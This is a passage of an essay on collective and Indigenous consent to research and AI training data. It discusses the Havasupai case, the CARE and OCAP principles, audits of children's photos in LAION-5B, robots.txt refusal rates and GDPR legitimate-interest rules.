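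The declaration applies this standard more strictly to some matters than to others. It forbids relocating a people without its consent. For laws and for projects on Indigenous land, it requires governments to consult in good faith "in order to obtain" consent, and lawyers disagree about whether this amounts to a veto. The declaration also recognises a right to control cultural heritage, traditional knowledge and genetic resources, but it never mentions data, so supporters of Indigenous data sovereignty argue that the right extends to data. Their argument is easier to accept for a recording of a sacred song than for a satellite image of a forest.

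In the United States, tribal law often spells out what the standard requires. *Using Indigenous Standards to Implement the CARE Principles* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2022) collects requirements that tribes set for researchers. One document forbids research until every potentially affected community and individual has approved it after full disclosure. Others require researchers to report regularly to the Tribal Council, or make all the data the tribe's property and require its return when the study ends. Carroll and colleagues also want tribes to be able to review findings for mistakes and stigmatising language before publication.

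Taiwan requires something similar by national law. According to *Social and Communicative Functions of Informed Consent Forms in East Asia*, researchers who study Indigenous people there need the group's consent as well as each participant's, and need the group's again to publish. When that article appeared, officials were still working out how a group would give consent.

*Seeking consent for research with indigenous communities* assessed 38 guidelines and found that some promised to protect a community from harm without explaining how. Some also suggested getting broad consent for "future research", advice a researcher could follow and still repeat what happened to the Havasupai.

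### From open data to data with a guardian

First Nations in Canada developed four principles, known as OCAP, for controlling their data. In a health survey on a reserve, **ownership** means the community collectively owns the information, much as a person owns their own medical details. **Control** means it has a say at every stage, from choosing the questions to publishing the results. **Access** means it can see and use the data wherever it is, and decide who else can. **Possession** means physically holding the data, which matters because whoever has the file can copy it. The First Nations Information Governance Centre, which holds the OCAP trademark, runs a data centre that gives researchers access to unpublished results from surveys it leads.

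Scientists have mostly moved in the opposite direction. In 2016 a group of them published the FAIR principles, under which research data should be findable, accessible, interoperable (able to work with other data) and reusable. FAIR data doesn't have to be open to everyone, but the principles are meant to make reuse easier. If the Havasupai data had been perfectly FAIR, more laboratories could have used it sooner.

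The CARE principles were a response to this. Indigenous researchers and others drafted them at a workshop in Botswana in November 2018, and the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, released them the next year. Carroll, Garba and colleagues (2020), in *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*, already named machine learning and secondary use among the reasons for them. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* complains that FAIR ignores differences in power and the history behind the data. The four principles would have changed the Havasupai project in these ways:

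- **Collective benefit.** The tribe would have gained something from each study. It wanted help with diabetes and got little from research on migration.
- **Authority to control.** The tribe would have decided about the schizophrenia study and about each transfer of blood to another laboratory. This principle includes both collective and individual rights to free, prior and informed consent.
- **Responsibility.** The researchers would have had to show openly how they were using the blood and how that supported the tribe, so Tilousi would not have learned about it at a student's examination.
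- **Ethics.** The Havasupai's own values would have counted in deciding what was harmful. The records would also have stated where the blood came from and any limits on its reuse.

CARE is meant to work alongside FAIR. Carroll, Herczog and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalizing the CARE and FAIR Principles for Indigenous data futures*, propose that a dataset mixing Indigenous and other data should carry a machine-readable record of its origin, which also identifies whom to ask for permission. Combining the two makes sense, since a people can't govern data that nobody can find. A computer can check whether a file has a proper identifier, but finding out whether a use respects people requires talking to them. In 2021 there was no agreed way to assess whether a project met the CARE principles.

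The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home*, published about six years after the principles, asks users to apply CARE to data collected long ago as well as to new data. It also tells them to follow a people's own framework wherever one exists and to treat CARE as a minimum. A researcher whose dataset covers fifty peoples may therefore face fifty sets of rules. That is inconvenient, but a single international rulebook would again leave the decision to someone other than the people concerned.

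Māori data sovereignty is one of these local frameworks. The Māori Data Sovereignty Network, Te Mana Raraunga, published its principles in 2018. They cover data about or from Māori, including data on their language and environment. They are unusually direct about conflict within the group, saying that an individual's rights must be balanced against those of their groups and that in some contexts the collective right prevails. New Zealand's government has adopted part of this thinking in its Integrated Data Infrastructure, a large research database with an access protocol based on Māori concepts. *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* (2026) encourages universities to go further and pay for communities to govern their data on their own terms.

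Many Māori writers prefer to speak of guardianship rather than ownership. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) reports on a workshop by the technologist Amber Craig, who treats information as a living *taonga*, or treasure, that people look after but do not own. Unlike an owner, who may sell a recording to the highest bidder, a guardian has duties to ancestors and descendants that a good price doesn't cancel.

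### The Indian Health Service and the emergency rule

American regulators had already faced a version of this question in the 1990s, while writing the rule on emergency research without consent. They argued for the rule partly on grounds of justice, because a strict consent requirement could exclude minority patients, as it had in the head injury cooling trial.

The Indian Health Service supported the rule's aim but saw that this argument treated two problems as one. Some patients have no relative present because the family has no telephone, while others have relatives who would refuse because they distrust research. Waiving consent helps the first group get into the trial, but it enrols the second against their wishes. If 5% of patients would refuse in one town and 40% in another, enrolling 200 in each under the waiver would put 10 unwilling people into the trial in the first town and 80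 in the second. The Indian Health Service concluded that in distrustful communities it is more just to ask for consent than to aim for high enrolment, and that if a community doesn't agree to host a trial, researchers should consider going elsewhere.

The FDA accepted this analysis and said it would never write a rule allowing a waiver "where if consent were requested, it would be refused". Yet the rule sets no limit on the expected refusal rate. The agency relied on community consultation and family objections, so the ethics committee must notice when a community is unwilling and act on it. The FDA said that respecting such unwillingness lets the community express its views.

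The second dispute was over the FDA's question of whether its rule should override stricter state and local laws. The Indian Health Service objected that this would break with a long-standing federal policy of not restricting tribal sovereignty, and argued that leaving tribal authority alone would not measurably harm emergency research. It also warned that Native people would see the rule as putting them at risk for the good of others, and would have one more reason to distrust both research and the government. The FDA decided not to override local law, for the general reason that overriding it would prevent extra protections and conflict with the community norms on which the rule was based.

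Another commenter wanted the rule to require a tribal government's approval, not just consultation. The FDA replied that this was unnecessary because the rule left in force any power tribes already had to approve or reject research. It mentioned that companies had recently tested vaccines, including ones against hepatitis A and rotavirus, on reservations under tribal rules. But a tribe without its own research law gets only consultation, like any other community. And if an ambulance takes a tribal member to a city hospital outside the reservation, even an existing tribal law may not apply to a trial there.

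### Speech, songs and dictionaries as training data

These frameworks developed around blood samples and survey answers, which researchers have to collect in person. AI developers can copy material in a people's language from the web without meeting any of its speakers.

In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, invited people to read sentences aloud in *te reo* Māori, the Māori language. About 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of speech in ten days, enough to train a speech recognition model. The volunteers knew who was asking and what the recordings were for. Te Hiku considers itself the data's guardian and wrote a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Anyone who wants to use the data has to ask, respect Māori values and pass the benefits back to Māori. The alliance lists the licence among the local frameworks that should come before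 CARE.

A licence binds only people who get the data from the licensor. In 2022 OpenAI released a speech recognition model, Whisper, whose training data included well over a thousand hours of Māori speech from the web. Te Hiku publicly asked where the recordings had come from and who had given permission to use them. It could protect its own 300 hours because it held the files, which is why OCAP includes possession, but it could not control Māori speech that others had put online.

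The Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which documents a family of Indigenous languages in Canada, has been more confrontational. *IKTRACE* (2026) reports that the project bans unauthorised data mining and, in one case, demanded the deletion of improperly extracted data that had turned up in AI repositories.

Older recordings raise a further problem because the people on them are dead. In 1890 the anthropologist Jesse Walter Fewkes recorded members of the Passamaquoddy tribe in Maine on wax cylinders, and the Library of Congress has since put restored versions online. A singer who agreed to be recorded could not have foreseen the web. *Substituted judgment* doesn't work here because nobody living knew the singers. *Informed proxy consent for ancient DNA research* suggests a better approach. Descendants who consent to the study of ancient remains usually act for a group that spans generations,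 and don't claim to know what one dead person would have wanted. The present-day Passamaquoddy can decide about the songs on the same basis.

They have done so partly through Traditional Knowledge Labels, digital tags provided by the organisation Local Contexts that a community adds to a catalogue record. A label might identify the proper source of a song, or state that only certain people should hear it or that nobody should sell it. Carroll and colleagues call the labels an "extra-legal" mechanism that corrects records of material often collected under duress and with questionable consent. A conscientious listener can follow a label, but it has no legal force of its own, and a program that downloads the audio may not keep the catalogue record with it. If a developer then trains a model on the file, the model's weights will not preserve the label.

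The demands broadened in 2026. Park's *AI Governance Shaped by Indigenous Peoples* (2026) introduces an article, written with Gio Lugo Miole, that calls for Indigenous peoples to have real authority over how AI systems are developed, including the use of their languages and cultural materials. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study with teachers in Hawai'i, describes the fear that companies will train models on cultural resources and give nothing back. In November, Hill reported that Craig fears technology companies will take Māori knowledge overseas and sell it back to Māori by offering to tell them about their own ancestry. Craig compares this to the surveying and taking of Māori land. Her community at Papawai Marae, a Māori meeting place, is considering how to bring back data about its land and water and store it on its own ground.

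The comparison with land is imperfect because a community still has its story after someone copies it. But the community can lose control over who tells the story and miss out on the money others make from it. These losses support a claim to be asked for permission and to share in the benefits more clearly than a claim to own every copy.

### Who speaks for a people?

The Havasupai had an elected council that the federal government recognised, so the researchers knew whom to ask and did so, but many other peoples are harder to consult.

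Kabata contrasts them with the San of southern Africa, who are scattered across several countries. In 2009 researchers sequenced the DNA of four San elders from Namibia, reading one man's whole genome and parts of the others'. Three universities' ethics committees and the Namibian health ministry had given permission. The elders couldn't read or write, so they gave their consent on video. After publication, San organisations protested that nobody had asked for their collective consent and that words such as "bushmen" were demeaning. The researchers answered that the participants had chosen those words themselves.

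It was unclear whether the organisations had the authority they claimed. The "San leadership" consisted of three bodies, including a regional charity based in Namibia and a council with a mandate only in South Africa. The researcher Botes later found that San people in South Africa made their own decisions without referring to that council. But Botes thought the elders probably hadn't understood the consent process, which was in English, and that the researchers should have sought the council's agreement as an extra protection. In 2017 the San leadership issued a code of research ethics that requires community approval, but it remains unclear who would give that approval outside South Africa.

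*What is the role and authority of gatekeepers in cluster randomized trials*, an article on trials that enrol whole communities, argues that someone may give permission for a group only if the group is a well-defined community and the person has legitimate authority over the matter. Otherwise, researchers should consult members but not seek permission for the group. Without this rule, researchers who need a signature would be tempted to choose the friendliest of several self-appointed leaders. Still, it would be unfair to penalise a people for weak institutions when governments have refused to recognise it or divided it between states. Until members have settled who represents them, researchers can consult several bodies, publish any disagreement and treat a serious objection as a reason to stop. Groups that have never had a government, such as patients with the same disease, need a different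 arrangement.

### Members who disagree or live elsewhere

Even a legitimate council doesn't represent everyone's wishes. The Navajo Nation, for example, placed a moratorium on genetic research before the Havasupai discovered what had happened to their blood. *Perspectives on Genetic Research*, which reports a survey of Navajo community members, states that its results don't represent the whole tribe and describes benefits that genetic medicine might bring. A Navajo woman with cancer might want to join a genetic study despite the moratorium.

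According to Carroll and colleagues, about 78% of people who identify as American Indian or Alaska Native live off tribal lands. Tribal citizens keep their citizenship when they live elsewhere, but the tribe's power to inspect a laboratory or stop a study largely ends at the reservation boundary. Some of the 78% aren't enrolled in any tribe, so it is unclear which council could speak for them.

*Ask the people* describes workshops where Australian experts met to write guidelines for genetic research with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples. The participants could not agree on whether to expect collective or individual consent, and the organisers decided not to force a consensus.

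The case is easy when a council consents to research and a member refuses. The member stays out, because the council can permit researchers to approach its citizens but cannot consent to take part on their behalf. The Declaration of Helsinki includes this rule for capable adults, as do the tribal codes that require approval from both communities and individuals.

The harder case is a tribal member who agrees to join a study that her tribal council has refused. I think whether she can take part should depend on how the study uses her membership. If researchers recruit her because she is Navajo and plan to publish findings about Navajo people, they are using her to study a group that has refused, and the refusal should count. If she is one of 50,000 cancer patients in a study that reports nothing by tribe, the council's claim is much weaker, and blocking her would deny her a chance to help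 herself and others. The researchers would then have to promise that nobody will later sort the data by tribe. Stories and songs need a different rule, since a member who knows a ceremonial song may have learned it on condition that she doesn't pass it on.

### Does group control block useful research?

Juengst (1998) argues in *Groups as Gatekeepers to Genomic Research* that asking groups for permission is confused from the start. Geneticists who study human populations are interested in *demes*, groups whose members mostly have children with one another. Researchers can't identify a deme before the research begins, so they can't ask it for permission. A deme also has no moral standing, because it is a statistical pattern without a shared life or institutions. Researchers could ask a social group, such as a tribe, to stand in for the deme. But attaching the tribe's name to the findings exposes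 it to risks, and its approval can't protect it from those risks.

If one tribe refuses a study and a closely related neighbour accepts, the results will still reveal a good deal about the tribe that refused. Juengst concludes that unless researchers can avoid targeting social groups or find other ways to protect them, individuals may have to protect the groups they care about, and scientists should warn those individuals that they may need to.

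His argument about demes is persuasive for research that samples people across a continent and looks for patterns. It applies much less to the Havasupai, because the researchers chose a particular tribe, negotiated with its council and published about it by name. His point about the neighbour shows only that refusal gives incomplete protection. A householder who refuses to sell can't stop his neighbours from selling, but he still keeps the builders out of his own garden. Leaving protection to individuals would do little for a group, because each donor can withhold only her own sample and a few willing donors are enough for a study.

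There is also a practical worry that getting permission takes time and some peoples will say no. Researchers may then never propose some studies, and the harm is hard to measure because those studies leave no record. If peoples are missing from medical databases, doctors may know less about which drugs suit them. Missing data can also affect what AI models say about them. Carroll and colleagues themselves warn that researchers who avoid Indigenous data because they are unsure of the rules effectively erase Indigenous peoples and produce biased results.

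But a lack of such controls doesn't guarantee researchers access to data either. When the Human Genome Diversity Project proposed to sample 400 to 500 isolated groups, Indigenous groups issued at least 30 declarations denouncing it, Kabata reports. ASU lost all access to the Havasupai reservation. The vaccine trials that the FDA mentioned went ahead under tribal rules. These examples show that peoples with the power to refuse sometimes agree, and that peoples who feel cheated stop cooperating, though they don't prove that control increases the total amount of research.

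Outside institutions can also undermine agreements that work. The US National Institutes of Health require many of the researchers they fund to deposit genetic data in shared databases, with an exception where tribal law forbids it. Carroll and colleagues report that journal editors have nevertheless asked some researchers to deposit data the researchers had promised a tribe not to share.

### Consent or self-government?

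Most of these objections depend on the idea that collective consent is individual consent on a larger scale. On that view, a people would need something like a single will to consent, and every dissenter would be evidence that it lacks one.

Defenders of Indigenous data sovereignty reject the assumption. Carroll and colleagues stress that tribes are nations whose citizenship is a political status, and are not simply ethnic groups or vulnerable populations. When Norway forbids a foreign company to drill off its coast, the decision stands because its government has authority over the matter. It doesn't depend on every Norwegian agreeing or on anyone's mental capacity to consent. Similarly, a Tribal Council that turns away a genetic study is exercising a power of government rather than predicting what its members would say. Members who disagree can argue, vote and stand for election.

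This seems to me the best account of what a people does when it refuses, and it explains why the council's decision can't replace the individual's. A government may close its territory to researchers, but it can't agree to a blood test on a citizen's behalf. The account also explains why a council is a poor model for a relative deciding for a patient, since the relative has to work out what that particular patient would want.

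But governments can be wrong, unrepresentative or corrupt, and their citizens have rights against them. If a tribal council's authority over data is political, like a government's, its members can fairly ask for public reasons, a way to appeal and some protection for minorities within the tribe. Defenders who cite self-government to answer outsiders' objections can't then treat the council's decision as beyond criticism by its own members.

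Self-government also works best when outsiders have to enter a people's territory. The Havasupai could banish ASU because its researchers had to enter the canyon to draw blood. A company that trains a model on recordings from a public website never enters anyone's territory, so tribal law can bind it only if another government's courts will enforce that law. Where they won't, the people can still refuse, but must rely on the developer to look for the refusal and respect it.

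## Whose material is in AI training data, and were they asked?

Developers of general AI models rarely ask permission from the people whose words and pictures they use. Sometimes they get it from someone else, such as the company that runs a website. Often they rely on a law that lets them use material unless its owner objects.

### Where the material comes from

Much AI training data comes from crawlers, programs that copy web pages. Common Crawl, an American non-profit organisation, has crawled the web since 2008 and lets anyone use its copies. LAION, a German non-profit, extracted image links and their captions from those copies and in 2022 published 5.85 billion of these pairs as LAION-5B, which developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Nobody asked the people in the pictures, and Schuhmann and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in their paper *LAION-5B* that some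 of them might not have consented even to the original upload.

Developers also buy access to archives. In 2024, for example, Reddit licensed its users' posts to Google. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found that some news sites block all the popular AI crawlers except one, because they have a licensing agreement with that crawler's owner. A newspaper's permission may settle the copyright in its articles, but the people in those articles have not agreed to their use in training.

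Some developers have used pirated copies of books. In 2025 an American judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train models on books it had bought and scanned, but not build a permanent library of pirated ones. The company agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle the case. Buying a book doesn't involve asking the author about training.

Chatbot companies could easily ask their users for consent, because users have accounts. In 2025 Anthropic asked its ordinary users whether it could train on their conversations, with the setting switched on by default. A user who leaves it on may have agreed for himself, but if he has pasted in his sister's letter or described his mother's confusion, they have not agreed.

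Developers also train models on text that other models have written. They may need permission from the company that owns the other model, but there is no human author to ask. That model was itself trained on people's work, though, and if those people never gave permission, using the model's output doesn't change that. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, warn that generated material can be used to train models that generate more, and that each round moves further from what the original people agreed to.

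Even when someone set terms for using their material, the record of them often gets lost. Noh (2026), in *The Data We Don't See*, reports an audit of more than 1,800 training datasets by the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that traces where such data comes from. The audit found that more than half of the licences were wrongly categorised and that over 70% of the datasets lacked important information about who made the material.

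### Children, patients and the dead

Human Rights Watch (2024) reported in June that it had found 170 photos of Brazilian children in LAION-5B. In one, a two-year-old touches her newborn sister's fingers, and the caption and embedded data give both girls' names and the hospital's location. A month later, Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) reported 190 photos of Australian children. The researchers had reviewed fewer than 5,850 entries, under 0.0001% of the dataset, so there are probably many more such photos. But they didn't describe those entries as a random sample, so nobody can reliably estimate the total from them.

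Some of the people who posted these photos had tried to keep them private. One picture came from a YouTube video that its maker had set to "unlisted" so that it would not appear in search results. Other photos showed First Nations children. Many First Nations peoples restrict the reproduction of photos of the dead during mourning, and nobody can apply that restriction to a picture once a model has been trained on it.

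LAION had already withdrawn the dataset in December 2023, after the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to images of child sexual abuse in it. In August 2024 LAION released a new version without 2,236 links that matched lists of known or suspected abuse images, though many of those links were probably dead (LAION, 2024). It also removed links to the children's photos that Human Rights Watch had reported. Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024) gives 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children, while LAION lists 399 links. One photo can show several children, which may explain part of the gap. LAION says it removed every match, although it could confirm private information in only some of them.

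Models trained on the earlier version did not change. LAION disputed that these models could reproduce personal data verbatim, and urged families to take the photos off the public web so that nobody could collect them again. This is sensible advice for a parent who knows about the photo and controls the website, but schools and hired photographers had uploaded some of the pictures, and a child can't be expected to search billions of links.

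Human Rights Watch also argues that training on real children helps models make convincing fakes of any child. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that Australia's online safety regulator received more than 100 reports in three months about accounts that misused school photos, often with AI. But the abusers took those photos directly from school websites and social media, so removing a child's photos from a training set would not have stopped them. The objection that nobody asked the child or a parent still applies, even if training on the photos doesn't lead to such fakes.

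In a later audit, *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) examined a random 0.1% of CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion images and captions from Common Crawl that people had downloaded over two million times. They used software to read text in the images and flag personal details, then checked the flagged items by hand. They found 168 CVs and cover letters that they could match to real people online, which implies between 136,000 and 200,000 in the whole set. They also estimated that the face-blurring tool had missed at least 100 million faces.

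The sample included children's passports and birth certificates. One picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption. Hong and colleagues think parents may have agreed to such photos for a news article or blog. If so, they consented on their children's behalf to one use, and the developers then used the picture for another.

Training data also contains adults' medical details. In *Privacy in Image Datasets* (2026), Lohanimit, Wu and colleagues searched the smaller LAION-400M for pictures resembling pregnancy ultrasounds and identified 833. Many people post these scans to share the news with friends and family. Text-recognition software found names, places, dates and phone numbers on the images. Hong and colleagues also describe someone who found their medical records through LAION-5B and asked for them to be removed. A LAION developer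 replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

These audits looked at images, but people who can't consent probably appear even more often in text written by others. A woman might ask a carers' forum why her father, who has dementia, accuses her of stealing. A man might describe his wife's psychosis to strangers online because he needs help. Doctors publish case reports about single patients, usually with consent from the patient or a relative, but that consent is for teaching other doctors. The Pile, a text collection that many developers have used since 2020, includes a large archive of open-access medical articles. Training text also includes obituaries, memorial pages and old books that describe people who have died.

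People who cannot consent are hard to count in training data, because a program that can recognise a phone number can't easily tell whether a father described in his daughter's forum post is able to make decisions. The daughter can delete the post if she regrets it, but her father may not know it exists.

### How website owners refuse

The owner of a website can refuse crawlers with robots.txt, a public file that lists crawlers by name and the pages each one should avoid. Many owners use it to exclude OpenAI's GPTBot or Common Crawl's CCBot. In 2025 the internet company Cloudflare introduced Content Signals, an extra line in the file that owners can use to permit search engines but refuse AI training. Owners can also put a refusal in their terms of service. Some datasets have a removal form, but it helps only people who already know they are in the dataset.

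A robots.txt file is a request that a crawler can ignore. *terms.txt* (2026) calls robots.txt "a preference signal being asked to do the work of a licensing system". *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put robots.txt files on their own servers and found that some categories of crawler obeyed them more often than others.

A refusal may also come too late. CommonPool uses copies of the web from 2014 to 2022, before most website owners had thought of excluding AI crawlers. Anyone who wants the images has to download them again with a script, which did not check robots.txt by default when Hong and colleagues ran it in April 2025. About 21% of the links failed, 19% of them because the website denied permission. Websites therefore refused access to roughly 4% of the images, but the captions for those images were still in the dataset.

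The main limitation is that only the site's owner can write the file. A forum member who wants to keep her posts out of training has to persuade the owner, and her father has no way to refuse.

### How much of the web refuses

*Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, was the first large study of these refusals. It examined the websites behind three widely used training collections. According to *terms.txt*, robots.txt restrictions on AI crawlers covered almost none of the text in April 2023. A year later they covered more than 5% of it, and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4, one of the three collections, and often contradicted the same site's robots.txt.

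The newest and largest measurement, *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026), checked 3.4 million websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026 and found that only 1.3% refused AI training. The figures below, which include those from a 2024 study by Richard Fletcher of the Reuters Institute, show how much the result depends on which sites researchers choose.

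| Source | Sites | What they refused | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fletcher, end of 2023 | Top news sites in ten countries | OpenAI's crawlers | 48% |
| Longpre and colleagues, 2024 | The 2,000 sites supplying the most text | AI crawlers | 26.5% |
| Longpre and colleagues, 2024 | Random sites from the same collections | AI crawlers | 3.4% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025 | The 1,000 most visited sites | GPTBot | 25.2% |
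| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025 | The 100,000 most visited sites | GPTBot | 13.4% |
| Lawenda, October 2026 | Listed sites in five countries | AI training | 0.7% to 3.8% |

Large professional sites refuse far more often than small ones. They also supply a lot of text, so a small share of sites can withhold a large share of the useful material.

Even Lawenda's figures are probably too low, because he took his lists of websites from Common Crawl, which rarely records sites that block its crawler. To measure the error, he also drew 10,000 random addresses from Slovakia's official register. Of the working sites among them, 4.3% refused, compared with 2.9% on the Common Crawl list, so the list had missed about a third of the refusals.

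The other 96% did not necessarily agree. Lawenda also worked out who had written each refusal, and in the Czech Republic 78% came from the online shop platform Shoptet. Between August and September 2026, a line refusing AI training appeared on nearly all the Shoptet shops he sampled from web archives. This happened because Shoptet had added a setting that refuses training unless the shopkeeper changes it, not because thousands of shopkeepers each decided to refuse. Without Shoptet's refusals, the Czech rate would fall from 3.8% to 0.8%.

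On platforms that refuse by default, 60% to 95% of sites carry the refusal, compared with at most 2.1% on platforms where owners have to switch it on themselves. The platforms have different customers, so the default may not explain the whole gap, but its size suggests that the numbers mostly reflect the companies' default settings. Site owners who never saw the setting have not decided either to refuse or to take part.

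People who write rules for AI crawlers usually refuse them access. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) looked at the largest sources in two parts of CommonPool and found that, for every AI crawler it checked, over 80% of the rules naming that crawler blocked it completely. These people chose to write a rule, so they don't represent everyone else, but they are the only group here whose opinion the files clearly record.

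### What the law requires in place of consent

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining (automated analysis), unless the rightholder has expressly reserved this use. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to identify and respect these opt-outs. Lawenda notes that German law requires opt-outs for online works to be machine-readable, while Slovak law doesn't prescribe any form. As of October 2026, the EU's Court of Justice had not decided whether this text and data mining exception covers training a language model. Britain's 2014 exception covers only non-commercial research.

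Personal data falls under a separate law, the GDPR, and Britain has kept a similar one. A company needs a legal basis for using information about identifiable people, even if that information is already public. Consent is one of six such bases. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners often rely on another basis for data they have already collected, because it is too late to ask for consent.

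Developers mostly rely on **legitimate interests** as their legal basis. The developer must have a legitimate purpose and need the data for it, and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh that purpose. The developer applies this test itself, but people can object and a regulator or court can overrule it. In December 2024 Britain's data protection regulator concluded that this was the only basis available for training generative models on scraped personal data, and that developers still had to pass the test.

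In the EU, lawyers dispute whether legitimate interests are a good enough legal basis for training AI on personal data. On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed to settle the matter by writing this basis into the GDPR (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The new article would let developers rely on legitimate interests, without consent, when they use personal data to build and run AI (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). It is not yet law. The European Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027, and its members were reported to be still far apart (Ströbele Romero, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, 2026). The privacy group noyb objects to the change as "digital expropriation" (*AI*, 2026).

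Children get extra weight in the test, but their data has no general exemption from training. *Large image datasets* (2020) quotes the GDPR's introduction, which says children "merit specific protection" because they may be less aware of the risks. Brazil's law is stricter. A Human Rights Watch researcher told Fortune (2024) that it forbids processing a child's data without a guardian's consent, but the Brazilian photos were in LAION-5B anyway.

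Health data has stronger protection on paper. The GDPR prohibits its use unless a special exception applies, so legitimate interests alone are not enough. The exceptions include explicit consent and information that people have clearly made public themselves. A man who blogs about his own dementia has arguably made it public, but that exception doesn't cover a daughter's forum post about her father. On a plain reading, a developer who trains on her post needs another exception if the father is identifiable. A crawler would probably struggle to tell the two cases apart. The GDPR doesn't protect the dead, though some countries have their own rules.

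The law also requires some disclosure. Under the GDPR, companies that get personal data from a source other than the person it describes must tell that person, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Developers who collect billions of pages can easily claim this exception. The AI Act requires them to publish a summary of their training data. In the official template, they list the kinds of source and the most heavily scraped web domains, so someone who posted on a forum could learn that a developer used the forum but not whether it used her post.

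*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) observes that developers have become cautious about revealing their training data. They have some reason to be, because Human Rights Watch could find photos of children in LAION-5B only because LAION had published its list of image links. LAION was then criticized and removed the links to those photos, while companies with private datasets avoided both the criticism and the removals.

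### Can anyone agree to outputs that nobody can foresee?

Pistilli and Trevelin argue that even if developers asked everyone, people couldn't give meaningful consent. Informed consent requires a specific purpose and a reasonable idea of what may follow. But a general model can produce endless outputs that even its developers can't predict, so people who agree to the training can't give informed consent to what the model produces. For example, an actor might record her voice for audiobooks, and a model trained on the recordings could make her voice endorse a politician or read out hate speech.

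They add that she can't properly withdraw, because the recordings have already shaped the model. By agreeing today, she may also lose control later over how others see her, which they call the "autonomy trap".

UK Biobank, a medical sample bank, recruited about 500,000 adults between 2006 and 2010. They gave blood and health information under broad consent to medical research. Researchers have since used the data in ways few donors could have imagined, including to train AI models. If people must foresee the results of what they agree to, none of those donors gave valid consent.

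Some ethicists accept that conclusion, but it seems more reasonable to say that the donors consented to an arrangement, which can be clear even when its results are not. They knew the important facts about it, namely what kind of research it was for, who would look after their samples, who would decide on requests and how they could leave. Similarly, a novelist can validly sell the film rights to her book without being able to foresee the film. Pistilli and Trevelin themselves mention a theory that would allow this kind of consent, in which consenting means waiving particular expectations, something people can do without knowing everything that will happen next.

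Unpredictable outputs are therefore not enough to make consent impossible. But training a general model still differs from running a sample bank in ways that matter:

- UK Biobank's donors agreed to health research, while a general model may be used for almost anything.
- A sample bank checks each proposed study, but nobody checks each output of a chatbot.
- Medical studies mostly report results about groups. A model can imitate the actor herself, and listeners may believe she said the words.
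- A donor who leaves can stop new studies from using her sample, though not undo finished ones. A trained model continues to produce new outputs after the actor has left.

The terms determine how serious these differences are. If a studio trains a model only for audiobooks, keeps it on its own computers and promises to delete it after five years, the actor can understand the deal well enough to accept it. If the developer publishes the model's weights, nobody can enforce such limits, and she would have to agree to nearly any use of her voice. She could still do that knowingly, much as some authors give up their copyright. But Pistilli and Trevelin have a strong case against forms that ask for her recordings "to improve our services", because they don't tell her what she is giving up.

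The autonomy trap is less convincing as a separate objection. People who sell a house or get a tattoo also limit their later choices, and nobody thinks this alone makes their consent invalid. Losing later choices is a reason to explain the consequences carefully and not to rush anyone.

Broad consent also requires that the person was able to decide at the start. The father on the forum never joined anything, so better terms would not give him a say. For people who can decide, refusing takes less knowledge than agreeing. The actor doesn't have to know what a model might make her voice say before she refuses, and not knowing may be her reason for refusing. Even if Pistilli and Trevelin are right that nobody can fully consent, developers would still have a reason to ask, because people could refuse.

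## Which substitutes for consent could work for training data?

Most people whose writing ends up in a training set could say yes or no if a developer asked them. Medicine's substitutes for consent mostly serve patients who can't answer, so a developer who uses one has to show that it also suits people who can. The American rule on emergency research is a good one to test first, because it lists in detail what researchers owe to people they enrol without asking.

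### Training measured against the emergency rule

Suppose a company trains a general chatbot on text from the web. The table compares this with a drug trial in cardiac arrest.

| Condition | Trial in cardiac arrest | Training a general chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | The patient may die within minutes | No author is worse off if training waits |
| Asking is impossible | The patient is unconscious and no relative can decide in time | True of the dead and the untraceable, false of anyone with an active account |
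| Direct benefit | The patient may get a drug that saves her | An author may find the chatbot useful, but her own text makes no difference to that |
| Acceptable risk | Reasonable given the danger she is already in | Small for most people, serious for a few |
| Consultation | Researchers consult the community beforehand | Rare |
| Independent oversight | One committee approves the trial and another monitors the data | Nobody outside the company normally has to approve the data |
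| Being told afterwards | Researchers must tell the patient or her family | Almost nobody hears |
| A way out | The patient can leave at any time | An author may be able to block later collection, but the trained model remains |

The company could fix some of these failures by consulting people, publishing what it collected and paying for an outside review, but the first four conditions are harder to meet.

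The emergency rule concerns a danger to the participant herself, and training a model on an author's soup recipe does not protect the author from any danger. A developer might still say that training is urgent because a better model could help to find new drugs, and more people will die with every month of delay. Ian Roberts and colleagues made a similar argument about consent forms in emergency trials. This argument is stronger for a model that doctors will use next year, but even then the developer could write to people to ask for consent while its engineers prepare the computers.

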